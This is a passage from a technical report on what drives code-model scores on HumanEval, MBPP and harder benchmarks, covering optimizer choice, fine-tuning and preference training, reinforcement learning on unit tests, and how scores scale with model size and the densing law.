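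Estimates of Muon's advantage vary. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with 48% to 52% of the compute, or a loss 2% to 4% lower with equal compute. In those experiments, lowering the loss by 1% was equivalent to using roughly 20% to 40% more compute, which is close to the ratio for PolyCoder. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), which tested models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters, found a smaller saving of 10% to 15% of the tokens. It also combined Muon with muP to reduce the compute needed to search for settings.

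In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), the Muon optimizer gave a lower loss than AdamW in every comparison on equal data. But Muon's calculations took over half the training time, so AdamW was ahead on language models when both had equal time. Muon also depended more on tuning. With one randomly chosen configuration, its expected result was 13.7% worse than the best available, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

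The most useful experiment for HumanEval and MBPP comes from Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*. They pretrained 1.2B general models from scratch with each optimizer, on about 24 billion and 193 billion tokens, and then fine-tuned each model on a set of instructions with each optimizer. The scores are pass@1, averaged over three fine-tuning runs:

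| Pretraining tokens | Pretraining optimizer | Fine-tuning optimizer | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24B | AdamW | AdamW | 12.4% | 16.3% |
| 24B | AdamW | Muon | 15.7% | 18.2% |
| 24B | Muon | AdamW | 15.9% | 18.3% |
| 24B | Muon | Muon | 18.7% | 21.4% |
| 193B | AdamW | AdamW | 18.3% | 27.0% |
| 193B | AdamW | Muon | 17.5% | 28.9% |
| 193B | Muon | AdamW | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| 193B | Muon | Muon | 23.4% | 36.2% |

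Pretraining with Muon instead of AdamW raised the scores in all eight comparisons, by an average of 3.7 points on HumanEval and 4.7 on MBPP. Training on eight times as many tokens added 4.3 points on HumanEval and 12.8 on MBPP. The better optimizer therefore helped nearly as much as eight times the compute on HumanEval, but much less on MBPP.

The HumanEval result is less certain than it looks from the averages. Most of these differences are only three to ten problems. The three repeats also cover only fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how much scores would vary between two pretraining runs with the same settings. The comparison was probably not biased toward Muon, since the team took AdamW's settings from an earlier extensive search and gave Muon the same base learning rate.

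Zhao and colleagues also found that tuning can change an experiment's conclusion. When they continued pretraining at one fixed learning rate, models did better if they kept the same optimizer. This advantage disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each combination.

The same paper reports results for two 7B models fine-tuned on the same data. With AdamW, Llama 2 7B solved 36.8% of HumanEval and Qwen2.5 7B solved 76.6%. With Muon, they solved 42.1% and 78.5%. Changing the optimizer raised scores by 2 to 5 points, while the gap between the models was 36 to 40 points.

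### SantaCoder's design choices

Ben Allal and colleagues tested two other choices that developers make before training. One is whether to use multi-query attention. A standard model has many attention heads, each with its own "keys" and "values", the numbers it uses to look up earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, the heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory and speeds up generation.

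The other choice is fill-in-the-middle training, which cuts half of the training documents into three pieces and moves the middle piece to the end. This teaches the model to fill a gap between two pieces of code, which is useful in a code editor, but neither HumanEval nor MBPP tests it.

The team trained SantaCoder's base design with both features, and then trained it again without each one. These are the pass@100 scores after 118 billion tokens:

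| Model | HumanEval, Python | MBPP, Python | HumanEval, Java | HumanEval, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 36% | 67% | 35% | 33% |
| Standard attention | 38% | 70% | 36% | 37% |
| No fill-in-the-middle | 39% | 68% | 37% | 37% |

Models with each feature scored 1 to 4 points lower on HumanEval than models without it. No single difference is large enough to rule out chance, but the model without the feature scored higher in every comparison. Part of the gap for multi-query attention comes from model size, because the model with standard attention had 1.3 billion parameters instead of 1.1 billion.

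The developers kept both features because they expected faster generation to outweigh the small drop in scores and wanted a model that could fill gaps. A developer may therefore knowingly choose settings that lower a model's HumanEval score. Training the same design on twice as many tokens raised pass@100 by about 10 points, several times the drop from either feature.

### Fine-tuning sweeps

Fine-tuning runs are short, so researchers can try many settings. In *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on about 75,000 programming problems with answers, varying one setting at a time. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, which is dense, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

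| Learning rate | 14B, HumanEval | 14B, MBPP | 30B, HumanEval | 30B, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.3% | 81.7% | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.9% | 84.4% | 86.6% | 84.7% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 82.9% | 86.2% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 82.9% | 87.0% | 81.1% | 84.4% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 85.4% | 86.2% | 81.1% | 84.4% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 82.9% | 85.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 80.5% | 85.2% | 28.0% | 14.3% |
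| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 80.5% | 39.7% | 15.2% | 6.1% |

The 14B model's scores on each benchmark stayed within a range of about 6 points as the learning rate varied from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Some of that variation is noise. Fine-tuning this model with the same settings in four software packages gave HumanEval scores from 84.8% to 87.2%, a difference of four problems.

The 30B model's scores fell sharply when the learning rate was too low or the batches were too large. Its MBPP score dropped from 80.7% with 256 examples per batch to 16.9% with 2,048. Yang and colleagues suggest that smaller batches preserve more of the useful signal in the gradients. A simpler explanation is that the model took too few training steps with large batches. Three passes over 75,000 examples give about 880 steps with 256 examples per batch, but only about 110 with 2,048. In a separate sweep, longer training also raised the MBPP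 score, from 9.8% after one epoch to 83.6% after ten.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the 30B model solved 79.3% of HumanEval but only 24.1% of MBPP, although the two benchmarks test similar skills. The low MBPP score may therefore be a poor measure of the model's programming ability, possibly because the model hadn't yet learned to give its answers in the form the test required.

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) found in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* that the best learning rate also depends on how the software stores the weights. muP, which transfers learning rates between models of different widths, doesn't help with fine-tuning because the width of a finished model is fixed. So they train only the model's last layer, find the best learning rate for it, and convert that rate for the full model.

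If each of k layers lowers the loss by about the same amount, one step at learning rate η lowers it by roughly k × η. Keeping that total constant means dividing the learning rate by k. But when the software applies updates directly to 16-bit weights, many of the small changes are lost to rounding. The share that remains grows with η, so the loss falls by roughly k × η², and keeping the total constant means dividing the learning rate by √k instead.

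For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, which has 32 layers, the converted learning rate was 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit weights and 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ with 16-bit weights, eight times as high. Both versions scored 64.0% on HumanEval, up from 47.6% for the base model. The developers of the training data had reached 66.5% with their own recipe. A team that copied a learning rate from a paper without checking the number format could easily be off by a factor of eight.

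The choice of optimizer seems to matter less in fine-tuning. In a comparison by the PyTorch team, a model fine-tuned with AdamW scored 1.5 points higher on MBPP than one fine-tuned with Muon, but 1.4 points lower on the stricter MBPP+. Fine-tuning with either optimizer raised the model's MBPP score by at least 15 points.

### Where the evidence is missing

The measured differences between reasonable hyperparameter choices in pretraining are mostly 1 to 7 points. Better data has raised scores more in controlled experiments. Rewriting the training code raised Llama 3.1 8B's HumanEval score by 14.5 points, and training on synthetic exercises raised phi-1's by about 22. These experiments started from different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but poor tuning looks like a minor cause of the largest gaps unless a training run has gone badly wrong.

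The main weakness in this conclusion is that none of these studies pretrained code models of the same size at several learning rates or batch sizes and then scored each on HumanEval or MBPP. The large searches measured loss, which can predict HumanEval scores poorly, as it did for CodeParrot. The sweeps that used the benchmarks covered fine-tuning, where a run lasts minutes or hours and a bad setting is easy to spot and fix.

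Published reports also tend to leave out failed runs. A developer whose learning rate made training diverge would normally start again instead of releasing the model. Released models have therefore usually been trained with settings that worked reasonably well, which may be one reason tuning appears to explain so little of the difference between them.

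## How much is added after pretraining?

Choosing better pretraining settings usually raises scores by a few points. Training the finished base model further can raise its HumanEval score by 20 or 30 points. The gains on MBPP and on harder tests are much smaller, which suggests that a good part of the HumanEval gain comes from ability the base model already had but didn't show on the test.

### Base and fine-tuned models in one table

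A fine-tuned model has the same number of parameters as its base model, so a table sorted by size can easily mix the two. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang et al., 2024) reports a HumanEval score of 61.6% for both the 7B base model and the fine-tuned 0.5B model. The 0.5B base model scores only 28.0%, but a table without labels would suggest that size makes no difference.

Readers can confuse base and fine-tuned scores even when a table is labeled. Huang and colleagues list several models' pretraining tokens beside the HumanEval scores of their chat versions, as they note in the caption. StarCoder2 15B appears there with 4.1 trillion tokens and 72.6%, but it scored only 46.3% after pretraining, and fine-tuning added the other 26.3 points.

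The next table compares six models before and after fine-tuning. BigCodeBench is a harder benchmark of 1,140 Python tasks that use 139 libraries. The fine-tuned scores come from *Seed-Coder*, and the base scores come from the three reports named so far.

| Model | HumanEval, base | HumanEval, tuned | MBPP, base | MBPP, tuned | BigCodeBench, base | BigCodeBench, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
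| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 47.6% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 74.9% | 41.1% | 43.8% |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 51.8% | 83.5% | 72.2% | 77.7% | 45.6% | 43.6% |
| Yi-Coder 9B | 53.7% | 82.3% | 48.4% | 82.0% | 42.9% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.6% | 88.4% | 76.9% | 83.5% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 66.5% | 83.5% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 40.5% | 50.9% |
| Seed-Coder 8B | 77.4% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 85.2% | not reported | 53.3% |

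Fine-tuning narrowed the spread on HumanEval from 30 points to 14, mostly because the weaker base models gained more. It also changed the order. OpenCoder's base model scores 5 points higher than Qwen2.5-Coder's, but its tuned version scores 5 points lower.

Scores for fine-tuned models also depend heavily on the test setup. For the instruction-following version of Code Llama 7B, Hui and colleagues report 54.0% on MBPP, while Huang and colleagues report 39.9%.

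### Instruction tuning: from StarCoder to WizardCoder

Instruction tuning trains a base model on requests paired with good answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of someone asking for something and getting it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, applied this to the 15.5B StarCoder:

1. They started with CodeAlpaca, a public set of about 20,000 coding requests and answers.
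2. GPT-3.5 made each request a little harder, for example by adding a constraint, requiring more reasoning steps, including misleading code or demanding a faster program.
3. GPT-3.5 also answered the new requests. Three rounds of this produced about 78,000 examples in total.
4. They trained StarCoder on the examples for 200 steps, with 512 examples per step.

One request starts as a database query that selects all clothes. After three rounds, the query must also exclude a brand, restrict the price and color, sort by date and return only the first ten items.

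This is also a form of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The results were:

| Test | StarCoder | WizardCoder 15B |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.6% | 57.3% |
| HumanEval in eight other languages, average | 25.2% | 35.5% |
| MBPP, 500 problems | 43.6% | 51.8% |
| DS-1000, 1,000 data-science problems | 26.0% | 29.2% |

Each example had at most 2,048 tokens, so the 200 steps of fine-tuning processed at most 210 million tokens, about 0.02% of the trillion used to train StarCoder's base model. *StarCoder* describes an extra stage of ordinary Python training with about 35 billion tokens, which raised HumanEval from 30.4% to 33.6%. The instruction data raised the score by about seven times as many points with less than 1% as many tokens.

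Other comparisons show WizardCoder scoring slightly lower than StarCoder on MBPP, at 51.8% against 52.7%. But StarCoder's developers had measured the published 52.7% on a cleaned set of only 397 problems. After learning this, Luo, Xu and colleagues retested StarCoder on the usual 500 and got 43.6%. WizardCoder's real gain is therefore about 8 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same method raised a 34B version of Code Llama from 53.7% to 71.5% on HumanEval and from 56.2% to 61.2% on MBPP. The HumanEval gain is less certain. Liu and colleagues sampled 200 programs per problem and measured only 61.6% for the tuned model, which would cut the gain by more than half.

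### Why HumanEval rises more than MBPP

Base models usually score higher on MBPP than on HumanEval. Cassano and colleagues measured this gap in 51 of 57 combinations of model and programming language. In the table of six models, five of the base versions score higher on MBPP, but four of the tuned versions score higher on HumanEval.

Part of the gain from fine-tuning arises because base models do worse on HumanEval than they could. In the ByteDance team's tests, a chat-style prompt alone raised the Qwen2.5-Coder 7B base model from 61.6% to 72.0%, about two-fifths of the gain from full fine-tuning, and the 14B model from 64.0% to 83.5%, about three-quarters of the gain. These base models had probably seen similar exchanges in pretraining, so the prompt may not help other models. However, a better prompt and a lower temperature also gave StarCoder 7 of the 24 points that WizardCoder gained.

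On MBPP, for example, the base Yi-Coder 9B model solved 48.4% of problems with a plain prompt, but 69.4% when Huang and colleagues included three worked examples, even though they used the larger set of 500 problems. Much of the model's 34-point gain from fine-tuning probably also came from learning what the test required.

Another reason is that the tuning data may look more like HumanEval than MBPP. Matton and colleagues tested evolved instructions similar to WizardCoder's on Command R, and these also helped mainly on HumanEval. WizardCoder's seed data, CodeAlpaca, is also suspect because Yang and colleagues found reworded HumanEval problems in it. Luo, Xu and colleagues tried to remove such examples by retrieving the five training examples closest to each test problem and having GPT-4 decide whether any matched.

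A ceiling on MBPP scores is a weaker explanation. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 93.9% of MBPP in the tests by Hui and colleagues, so the 7B and 8B models still had room to improve.

BigCodeBench results support the view that HumanEval overstates the gain from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed BigCodeBench scores by −2 to +10 points, and changes of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B gained 27 points on HumanEval and 3 on BigCodeBench. OpenCoder gained the most on BigCodeBench, 10 points, and part of its tuning data covered the current usage of common Python libraries, which BigCodeBench tests.

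### What makes tuning data good

Harder requests seem to help, up to a point. Luo, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder separately on each round of their data, with 19,000 to 20,000 examples each time:

| Training data | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Original CodeAlpaca requests | 45.7% |
| After one round of making them harder | 56.1% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% |
| After three rounds | 54.3% |
| After four rounds | 51.2% |

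The WizardCoder paper concludes that the complexity of the training requests is the main source of the gain. The first round of rewriting supports this, but later rounds were harder still and did no better. Even the original requests raised StarCoder's score by 12 points. Combining the rounds worked best, so variety or quantity probably matters too.

A much stronger teacher, the model that writes the training data, can improve the student only slightly. The 15B WizardCoder scored 62.2% on HumanEval with GPT-4 as its teacher, 59.8% with GPT-3.5, and 55.5% with a 34B Code Llama. The first two scores differ by only four problems, although GPT-4 itself solved 88.4% of HumanEval and GPT-3.5 solved 73.2%. The Code Llama result doesn't show that an open teacher is enough on its own, because that teacher had first been trained on CodeAlpaca, which an OpenAI model had written.

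All three teams behind the newer models checked answers by running them. Huang and colleagues used a scoring model to pick good code snippets, had a teacher model write a problem, solution and tests from each one, and kept only the examples whose solutions passed the tests. Hui and colleagues did something similar in several programming languages. They also removed most examples without code, because too many such examples hurt code generation.

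The ByteDance team noticed that filtering with execution checks left mostly easy examples, because hard ones contained more errors. They therefore let the model revise a failed solution until it passed its tests or ran out of attempts, and dropped examples that a model rated below 3 out of 10 for difficulty. None of the three reports gives a score for the same model tuned without the execution checks, so the checks' effect on HumanEval and MBPP is unknown.

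The amount of tuning data varies widely. WizardCoder used 78,000 examples, while OpenCoder used 4 million general examples and then about 370,000 coding examples. Hui and colleagues used tens of millions of rough examples and then millions of better ones.

The whole fine-tuning recipe can make a large difference to scores even when the base model is the same. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B reached 64.0% on HumanEval in the experiments with transferred learning rates, while DeepSeek's own fine-tuned version scores 74.4%.

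### Preference optimization

Instruction tuning shows a model only good answers. Preference optimization shows it two answers to the same request and trains it to favor the better one. Both Hui and colleagues and the ByteDance team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × (change for the better answer − change for the worse answer))

Each "change" is how much the log-probability of that answer has risen since this stage began. σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and β is a constant that the developers choose. At the start both changes are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the log-probability of the better answer rises relative to that of the worse one.

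Code has an advantage here because a computer can often check which answer is better. Hui and colleagues ran answers to self-contained problems against generated tests, and used a language model to judge other code. The ByteDance team sampled hundreds of answers per request from their own model, ran them, and made about 20,000 pairs of better and worse answers from difficult examples.

Neither report gives separate gains for instruction tuning and DPO. For Seed-Coder, the two stages together added 7.4 points on HumanEval, or about 12 problems, and 3.2 points on MBPP. Instruction tuning used about 3 million examples, three times each.

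Of the six models, Seed-Coder gained the least on HumanEval, but its tuned version does best on harder tests. It solves 36.2% of MHPP, while the tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which scores higher on HumanEval, solves 26.7%. Ranking fine-tuned models by HumanEval alone would therefore miss what some of this training achieved.

### Reinforcement learning on unit tests

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes its own programs, software runs them against tests, and training makes the programs that pass more likely. The ByteDance team used the GRPO method to train a reasoning version of Seed-Coder, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

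GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before rescaling. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The team also dropped problems that the model solved more than 87.5% of the time, because it wrote long, repetitive reasoning on them.

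The Seed-Coder team first fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand worked solutions, many of them from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The resulting model solved 39.0% of a recent set of LiveCodeBench contest problems, compared with 36.5% and 37.9% for two other 7B models distilled in a similar way. Then 250 steps of reinforcement learning raised its score to 53.6%, about level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode (53.3%). The ordinary fine-tuned Seed-Coder solved 24.7%.

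The model that started from the instruction-tuned version scored higher right after the warm-up than the one that started from the base model, but during reinforcement learning it often fell back into the patterns of its earlier tuning data and ended up worse.

The team doesn't report HumanEval or MBPP scores for the reasoning model, so its gain there is unknown. The gain on HumanEval couldn't have been as large as on contest problems, since the instruction-tuned version already solved 84.8%. The higher score on contest problems also takes more computation. The model's reasoning hit the 64,000-token limit on more than 10% of problems.

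The scores of newer small models fit this shift toward harder tasks. The 7B IQuest-Coder from 2026 beats the tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on contest problems but not on HumanEval or MBPP. Its base scores are unpublished, so nobody can tell how much fine-tuning added on those two benchmarks.

### The compute that doesn't show

A fine-tuned model's parameter and token counts don't account for the model that wrote its training data. GPT-3.5 wrote WizardCoder's 78,000 fine-tuning examples, which contain at most 160 million tokens. If GPT-3.5 has 175 billion parameters, generating them took at most about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.1% of what it took to pretrain StarCoder.

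Training WizardCoder's teacher took most of the compute, as it did for phi-1. Training GPT-3, the teacher's predecessor, took over three times as many operations as training StarCoder. WizardCoder therefore drew on more resources than a 15B model tuned only on human-written answers would. The reasoning version of Seed-Coder likewise benefited from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning also adds compute. If the 128 in Seed-Coder's batch size counts problems, the model generated at most about 25 billion tokens during those 250 steps, which is under half a percent of the 6 trillion tokens in its pretraining.

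Some token counts also omit earlier pretraining. Hui and colleagues give 5.5 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-Coder, but they started from Qwen2.5, an already pretrained general language model. Huang and colleagues list 23.5 trillion, which evidently includes that earlier stage. For the 7B model, the usual rule gives about 2.3 × 10²³ training operations with the smaller figure and 9.9 × 10²³ with the larger. The larger result is about eight times what OpenCoder 8B used, yet OpenCoder's base model scored higher on HumanEval with a plain prompt.

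## How does the effect of size compare when the rest is held equal?

Some developers train one design at several sizes, on the same data and with much the same settings. Scores within such a family differ mostly because of size, so they show roughly how much size alone matters. In two well-known families from 2021 and 2022, a tenfold increase in parameters raised pass@1 on HumanEval by about 10 points. At that rate, a model would need nearly two tenfold increases in size to gain 18 points, which is CodeGen-Mono's lead over PolyCoder when both have 2.7 billion parameters.

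### Points per tenfold

Scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time the parameter count grows by the same factor, so it makes sense to measure the effect of size per tenfold step:

points per tenfold = (larger model's score − smaller model's score) / log₁₀(larger size / smaller size)

Codex scored 13.17% on HumanEval at 300M parameters and 28.81% at 12B. It gained 15.64 points for 40 times the parameters, or 9.8 points per tenfold increase in size. CodeGen-Mono went from 12.76% at 350M to 29.28% at 16.1B, a gain of 9.9 points per tenfold increase.

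Other families give quite different rates. The scores below come from Zan and colleagues, Hui and colleagues and, for phi-1, Gunasekar and colleagues:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder | 160M: 2.1% | 2.7B: 5.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-Neo | 125M: 0.8% | 2.7B: 6.4% | 4.2 |
| BLOOM | 560M: 0.8% | 176B: 15.5% | 5.9 |
| Codex | 300M: 13.2% | 12B: 28.8% | 9.8 |
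| phi-1 | 350M: 45% | 1.3B: 50.6% | 9.8 |
| CodeGen-Mono | 350M: 12.8% | 16.1B: 29.3% | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder (base) | 1.3B: 34.8% | 33B: 54.9% | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (base) | 0.5B: 28.0% | 32B: 65.9% | 21.0 |

Adding parameters raised scores much more in some model families than in others. The three lowest rates of improvement belong to two general models and to PolyCoder. Xu and colleagues cut PolyCoder's training short, which probably hid part of the benefit of size.

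Training compute also varies with model size within these families. The six Qwen2.5-Coder models each processed 5.5 trillion tokens, so the 32B model took about 64 times as much training compute as the 0.5B one. The rates therefore measure the combined effect of extra parameters and the extra compute needed to train them.

### What the PolyCoder gap is worth

CodeGen-Mono 2.7B scores 18.1 points higher than PolyCoder 2.7B. At 9.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, PolyCoder would have needed to be about 67 times larger, or roughly 180 billion parameters, to match it.

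The conversion assumes that PolyCoder would have improved with size as fast as CodeGen-Mono did, but scores within the PolyCoder family suggest slower improvement. At PolyCoder's rate of 2.8 points per tenfold increase in size, closing the gap would take a model more than a million times larger, which is unrealistic. A very large model can also score lower than a small one, as BLOOM does with 176 billion parameters and a score 8 points below the small CodeGen-Mono. The factor of 67 therefore describes how large the gap is and doesn't predict what a much larger PolyCoder would have scored.

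It also assumes a straight line. Looking up both scores on the measured curve for Codex avoids that assumption. PolyCoder's 5.6% falls between the 42M and 85M Codex models, at about 47M, and CodeGen-Mono's 23.7% falls between the 2.5B and 12B models, at about 4B. The ratio of these two sizes is a little under 90. Using pass@100 instead, with the rates of the Codex and CodeGen-Mono families, gives a factor of about 45 to 55. All these estimates are close to two orders of magnitude.

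Chen and colleagues made the same kind of conversion in 2021, when they judged GPT-Neo 2.7B roughly equivalent to an 85M Codex, which has 30 times fewer parameters. They also fine-tuned Codex on correct standalone functions and described the result as one or two orders of magnitude more parameter-efficient. That seems too high. The average gain was 6.5 points on pass@1, which corresponds to four or five times as many parameters at 9.8 points per tenfold increase.

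### Where the conversion breaks

A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the line relating score to size has to flatten at both ends. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's scores followed an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Between 12M and 25M parameters, Codex gained 1.2 points, a rate of about 4 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Between 2.5B and 12B, the rate was about 11.

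Comparing odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, roughly allows for the bend. In both Codex and CodeGen-Mono, each tenfold increase in size multiplied the odds by about 1.9 for scores between about 13% and 29%. If that held everywhere, a tenfold increase would take a model from 50% to 65%, but from 5% to only 9% and from 90% to only 94%. The smallest Codex models improved faster than this, so the rule is only an illustration, but it explains why a 4-point gain near the top can reflect the same increase in size as a 15-point gain in the middle.

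The two phi-1 models are near the middle of the curve, where it should be steep. Going from 350M to 1.3B parameters added 5.6 points, or 9.8 per tenfold increase in size, but that is a difference of only nine problems, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Without the synthetic exercises, the same increase in size added about 9 points, or 16 per tenfold. The exercises added 25 points to the 350M model, as much as 1.6 to 2.5 tenfold increases in size would add at those two rates.

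The gap between newer models is about the same when converted to an equivalent difference in size. Hasan and colleagues measured 6% on HumanEval for PolyCoder 2.7B and 51% for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, a much larger lead in points than CodeGen-Mono's. But in the same tests, Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 44% at 1.5B to 62% at 7B, or 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a 45-point lead is equivalent to 1.7 tenfold increases, a factor of about 50.

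### The densing law

If recipes keep improving, the number of parameters needed for a given score should keep falling. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to score as well. A 7B model that scores as well as a 14B reference model has a density of 2.

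They estimate the effective size in four steps:

1. They trained small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss on benchmark answers from model size and training tokens.
2. Most of those models were too weak to score above chance. So the team took well-trained models from its own MiniCPM series, with 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters, and fitted a sigmoid that converts loss into a score.
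3. For each model under study, they ran both formulas backwards, from the score to a loss and from the loss to the size of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.
4. They divided that size by the model's real parameter count.

The team applied this to 29 open base models released since Meta's first Llama in February 2023, using five benchmarks that include HumanEval and MBPP. The first Llama had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma 2 9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3 4B reached about 3. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. The team later extended the study to 51 models released up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, Tsinghua University's announcement of the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

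At 3.5 months per doubling, a factor of 67 would take about 21 months, but PolyCoder and CodeGen-Mono came out in the same year. The law tracks only the best model at each date, so a developer with a weak recipe can release a model that is almost two years behind it.

How fast the model size needed for a given score shrinks also depends on which models are compared. CodeGen-Mono 16.1B scored 29% on HumanEval in early 2022. About 15 months later, the 350M version of phi-1 scored 45% with 46 times fewer parameters, which implies a halving time of under three months. Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B, a base model from September 2024, scored 28% with 32 times fewer parameters than CodeGen-Mono, which implies a halving time of six months. Phi-1's training included exercises similar to HumanEval problems, which helped its score.

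Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate varies with the benchmarks and reference models, and that some developers over-optimize for benchmarks, which inflates scores. They analyze only base models because instruction data may resemble the tests, though many developers now mix such data into pretraining.

Longer training also raises a model's density. The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, while the first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The paper attributes much of the rise in density to more and better pretraining data. So a model that reaches the same score with fewer parameters didn't necessarily take less compute to train.

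### Facts don't seem to compress

Li (2026) challenges the law most directly in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Li argues that better training can make a model more skilled without making it larger, but that storing a fact, such as the year a museum opened, takes a minimum amount of space. If so, newer models should not store a greater number of obscure facts than older ones of the same size.

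To test this, Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and gave them to open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points to the score. Li then fitted scores for 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to both size and release date. If density doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero.

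Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions that require reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month among models of the same size. Li accepts the densing law for this kind of skill and rejects it only for stored facts.

Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size and dropped the roughly 15% that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. This probably makes knowledge look more closely tied to size than it is, though it is less clear why it would hide an improvement over time.

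Li's study doesn't include HumanEval or MBPP. The short exercises in these benchmarks need little beyond basic Python, so the skills they test should compress well, which is consistent with the large gains by small code models. Tasks that depend on remembering how hundreds of libraries work should compress less.

### What size buys once HumanEval is nearly full

The tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder show what happens as a benchmark fills up. Hui and colleagues tested all six sizes on HumanEval, MBPP, the library-heavy BigCodeBench, and LiveCodeBench problems from July to September 2024:

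| Parameters | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 61.6% | 52.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| 1.5B | 70.7% | 69.2% | 32.5% | 6.1% |
| 3B | 84.1% | 73.6% | 35.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B | 88.4% | 83.5% | 41.0% | 18.2% |
| 14B | 89.6% | 86.2% | 48.4% | 23.4% |
| 32B | 92.7% | 90.2% | 49.6% | 31.4% |
| Points per tenfold, 0.5B to 7B | 23.4 | 27.1 | 26.1 | 14.1 |
| Points per tenfold, 7B to 32B | 6.5 | 10.2 | 13.0 | 20.0 |

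(The text of their report gives 37.6% on LiveCodeBench for the 7B model, but the 18.2% in its table fits much better with the other sizes.)

Above 7B, increasing model size barely raises HumanEval scores. The 32B model solves only seven more problems than the 7B model, a difference that could easily be chance. On LiveCodeBench, it solves over 70% more problems than the 7B model, and the gain per tenfold increase in size is larger above 7B than below. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, beat the 32B model by 5 points on HumanEval and by 29 on LiveCodeBench.

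Converting scores into model sizes therefore stops working near the top of HumanEval. If a tenfold increase in size adds 6.5 points, a difference of three problems changes the implied size by a factor of almost two. Xiao and colleagues also warn that density estimates will need new benchmarks as models approach perfect scores on the current ones.

Size comparisons between base models are less reliable because their scores depend so much on the prompt. With a plain prompt, the 14B base version of Qwen2.5-Coder leads the 7B version by only about 2 points on HumanEval. With the ByteDance team's chat-style prompt, it leads by more than 11, so the apparent plateau was mostly due to the plain prompt.

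### Models of the same size on newer benchmarks

Models of similar size still score far apart on harder tests. Among tuned models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, Hui and colleagues measured LiveCodeBench scores from 7.1% (Code Llama) to 18.2% (Qwen2.5-Coder). The ranking also differs from the one on HumanEval. CodeQwen1.5 7B beats DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B by 9 points on HumanEval but scores about half as high on LiveCodeBench's contest problems (7.9% against 15.5%).

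Later results also show wide gaps between models of similar size. In the ByteDance team's 2025 comparison, six tuned models of about this size differed by up to 10 points on BigCodeBench. That is more than the 8 points Qwen2.5-Coder's base models gained on the same benchmark between 7B and 32B. On LiveCodeBench, the 7B IQuest-Coder of 2026 scores about 10 points higher than the tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

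Reinforcement learning made an even bigger difference. Seed-Coder's reasoning version scores 29 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the ordinary tuned version of the same size. That gap is as large as the one between the 0.5B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, although the two comparisons use different sets of problems.

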